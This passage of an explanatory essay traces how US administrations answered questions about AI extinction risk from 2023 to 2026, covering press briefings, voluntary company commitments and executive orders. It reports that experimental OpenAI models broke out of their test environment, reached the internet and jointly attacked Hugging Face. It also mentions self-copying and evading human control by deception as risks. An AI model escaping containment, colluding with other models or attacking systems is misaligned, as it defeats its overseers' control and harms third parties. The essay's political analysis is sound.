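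The warning gave the White House a far better opportunity than Doocy's question to say what it thought. It named extinction, contained no conditions that a reporter could leave out, and came from people the vice president had just invited to the White House. When a reporter asked about it, Jean-Pierre called AI "one of the most powerful technologies that we see currently in our time" and said the country had to mitigate the risks before it could seize the opportunities. *AI will kill us all* (2023), a political newsletter, reported that week that she would not say whether Biden believed mismanaged AI could lead to extinction.

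By Mowshowitz's account, nobody laughed this time, but her answer was hardly more informative than the one in March. She had now skipped the same question twice, once with a joke and once without, so the joke was probably not the reason she didn't answer the first time. People in Washington still found the subject funny, and the newsletter's full headline was "AI will kill us all — the WH press shop first".

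Like the White House, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, stopped short of agreeing with the statement. He shared it on Twitter and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this".

Biden himself went a little further on 1 June, when he told graduates of the Air Force Academy that some scientists he had met were very worried that AI could "overtake human thinking". He didn't say that he shared this fear, a version of the worry about losing control of AI, but he raised it unprompted, two months after the exchange, and didn't treat it as a joke. He met another group of AI experts in San Francisco on 20 June. The White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Seizing the Opportunities and Managing the Risks* (2023) records him telling them about AI's "enormous promise and its risks" and predicting more technological change in the next ten years than in the last fifty.

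### The commitments and the executive order

In July 2023, after earlier meetings, the administration secured voluntary promises from seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). They agreed to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, to guard the models against theft, and to develop ways to mark AI-generated content. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* reported that eight more companies, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, voluntarily made similar promises in September.

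Most of the dangers that the July text listed for companies to test for were familiar: help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, bias and discrimination. But the list also included a model's ability to copy itself. That ability matters mainly if a system might one day act against its developers' wishes and be hard to switch off, which is the danger Yudkowsky had in mind.

The executive order that Biden signed on 30 October 2023 was the first of these measures with legal force. It covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs, among other subjects. Its strictest part required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of their safety tests. The order's examples of the serious risks such models could pose were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human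 control by deceiving people.

The order included loss of control as one of three items in a definition. Yudkowsky would have found this far too little. The order required reports but gave the government no power to stop a training run, so a company could have built the machine he feared and complied in full. Still, seven months after Doocy's question, the president signed a text that included loss of control, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the White House laughed off the whole subject in 2023.

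### Whether Doocy's question led to any of this

On 4 April, Jean-Pierre referred to what she had said "last week". She may have been thinking of Doocy when she mentioned questions about a moratorium, since he had brought up an indefinite pause. Her remarks show that she remembered the subject and still had the same answer ready, but not that anyone called a meeting or drafted a rule because of him.

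The White House had many other reasons to act on AI. ChatGPT had been public for four months and GPT-4 for two weeks, the pause letter was getting wide news coverage, and the administration had been working on AI since before the Blueprint. A president's meeting with his science advisers also takes time to arrange, so staff may well have planned the April one before Doocy asked his question.

Officials sometimes said what had affected Biden. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press in October 2023 that the two of them had watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David. The villain is an AI that has escaped human control, and Reed said that the president "saw plenty more to worry about" afterwards. One aide's anecdote, told to promote a new policy, is thin evidence, but no one has offered even that much to show that Doocy's question affected Biden.

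### The Trump administration before September 2026

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. Three days later he signed his own, which effectively ended the testing requirements, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. His officials were openly scornful of the worries behind the old order, and far more dismissive than Jean-Pierre had ever been from the podium. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that February that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, talked about a "doomer industrial complex".

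By the spring of 2026 the same administration was discussing government review of new models before their release, an idea its own officials had mocked. Platformer attributed this to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding ways to break into software that the government considered it a national security risk. Its columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models. The column's headline calls this a "doomer moment", which is a stretch, because a doomer is usually someone who expects AI to kill everyone, and the officials were afraid of hackers.

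Trump was still reluctant. On 21 May he refused to sign an order on the subject and called off the ceremony. Fortune (2026) reported that he told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. On 2 June he signed a weaker version, which set up a framework for the government to vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before their release, according to WBOC (2026), an American television station. In WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, two officials said that the earlier draft had specified 90 days and that senior aides had to persuade Trump he could not put the matter off indefinitely. WIRED wrote that the earlier draft would have required companies to give access, while Fortune reported a description of it as a voluntary collaboration.

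### September 2026

As President Trump was leaving Dallas on 10 September 2026, a reporter asked him whether he had concerns about AI leading to human extinction, a question very close to Doocy's. "No, I don't have any," he said. He was worried instead about losing the race with China, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*.

The warnings that week came from inside the industry. Researcher Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, writing that AI developers sincerely thought the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Two days after Trump's answer, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk echoed him. OpenAI had also reported that some of its experimental models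 had broken out of their test environment, reached the internet and worked together to attack Hugging Face, a site where developers store code.

Trump's position shifted from day to day. On 13 September he accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no specifics, and he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). The next day he published six posts on his social network. "I am the Hoax Buster," he wrote in one, calling it a hoax that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World". He compared the idea to global warming, which he also calls a scam, and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". In posts quoted in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), he wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,'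 says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported that he considered efforts to limit the technology part of the conspiracy. A week later he still insisted that robots would not attack people any time soon, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

On 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House with Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Musk had signed the pause letter that Doocy cited in 2023, and Amodei had signed the Statement on AI Risk. Each company promised to have "robust internal controls", hire an independent auditor to check that they worked, and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports. CP24's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), an Associated Press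 report, quotes the accord as adding that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also mentions protections against unintended access to systems, which after the Hugging Face attack could mean stopping hackers from breaking in or stopping models from getting out.

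An auditor could use those controls to look for almost any danger, including extinction, so the accord neither endorses the warnings nor contradicts the "hoax" posts. Its terms were also modest. CP24 noted that companies were already doing some of what it contained, or had promised to. Its basic design, voluntary promises announced at the White House, was the one Biden used in July 2023. Outside auditors and board committees would be an improvement if the companies give them real power. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Amodei, standing with the president, said the risks were "very real" and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

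Constantin reported that members of Congress had proposed new rules the week Trump spoke in Dallas. But by 14 September they appeared deadlocked, according to RTL Today.

### How reporters asked about AI in 2026

After the signing, Trump and the executives took questions for about half an hour. Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026) begins with a reporter asking who should be held accountable when an AI agent commits a crime such as hacking. "It's not AI, it's SI," Trump replied, saying he had officially changed the name to "super intelligence". Superintelligence is the usual term for the kind of machine Yudkowsky had warned about, but Trump meant it as praise. One reporter suggested that it was about more than a name. Another asked whether the accord was binding in any way, and Trump said, "I think it's morally binding, yeah." When asked what a bad actor could do with the technology, he talked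 about how it could be used for good in medicine.

These are ordinary questions for a president who has just signed something. No reporter set up a joke, and the transcript marks no laughter in that opening stretch. The reporters had an easier task than Doocy because they could now ask about an incident and a document. In March 2023, he had a magazine quotation predicting human extinction. This difference may explain the change of tone as much as any change in what journalists believed about extinction, which did not come up in those first questions.

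The way the White House evaded questions about AI risk had changed less. Like Jean-Pierre, who had responded to Doocy's question about extinction by remarking on his delivery, Trump responded to a question about accountability by remarking on vocabulary. Trump was also less patient with follow-ups. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Trump Handlers Cut Event* that he abruptly ended a press session, apparently the same one, when a reporter began to challenge him about having called rogue AI a hoax.

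It is unclear whether Doocy has asked about AI again. Roll Call labels everyone in the 2026 crowd "Question", so he could have been among them.

### What policy can reveal about belief

Neither president tried to stop the training of ever larger models, as someone who shared Yudkowsky's near certainty would have done. Very likely neither of them held his view, though an official could also have held it and thought a halt politically impossible.

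That still leaves a wide range of opinion. An official who put the chance of extinction at 5% could have supported everything Biden did in 2023, and so could one who thought extinction was nonsense but worried about bioweapons, because much of the same testing addresses both risks. The passages on self-copying and on evading human control are stronger evidence, because they are hard to explain unless somebody involved took loss of control seriously. But that person may have been a junior official, or an employee of one of the companies, which negotiated the July text with the White House. Biden's signature on a very long order is weak evidence of what he thought about one clause.

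The June order probably reveals more about Trump's views than the September accord, because he gave something up to sign it. He had said that he didn't want to slow the companies down, and then he let the government look at their models first. His aides' advice and a model that could break into computers persuaded him, so the order is good evidence that the administration took hacking seriously but poor evidence that it was worried about extinction. He gave up almost nothing by signing the accord. Midterm elections were five weeks away and data centres had become an election issue, so he had every reason to sign even if he still thought the whole thing was a hoax.

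Internal government papers would be better evidence than any of this. Jean-Pierre said in March 2023 that she did not want to get ahead of "our findings", which suggests that someone in the administration expected to produce some. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can start requesting files from Biden's White House in January 2030. A memo on the pause letter, or on how to answer a question about human extinction, would show what his staff thought of the warning in private.
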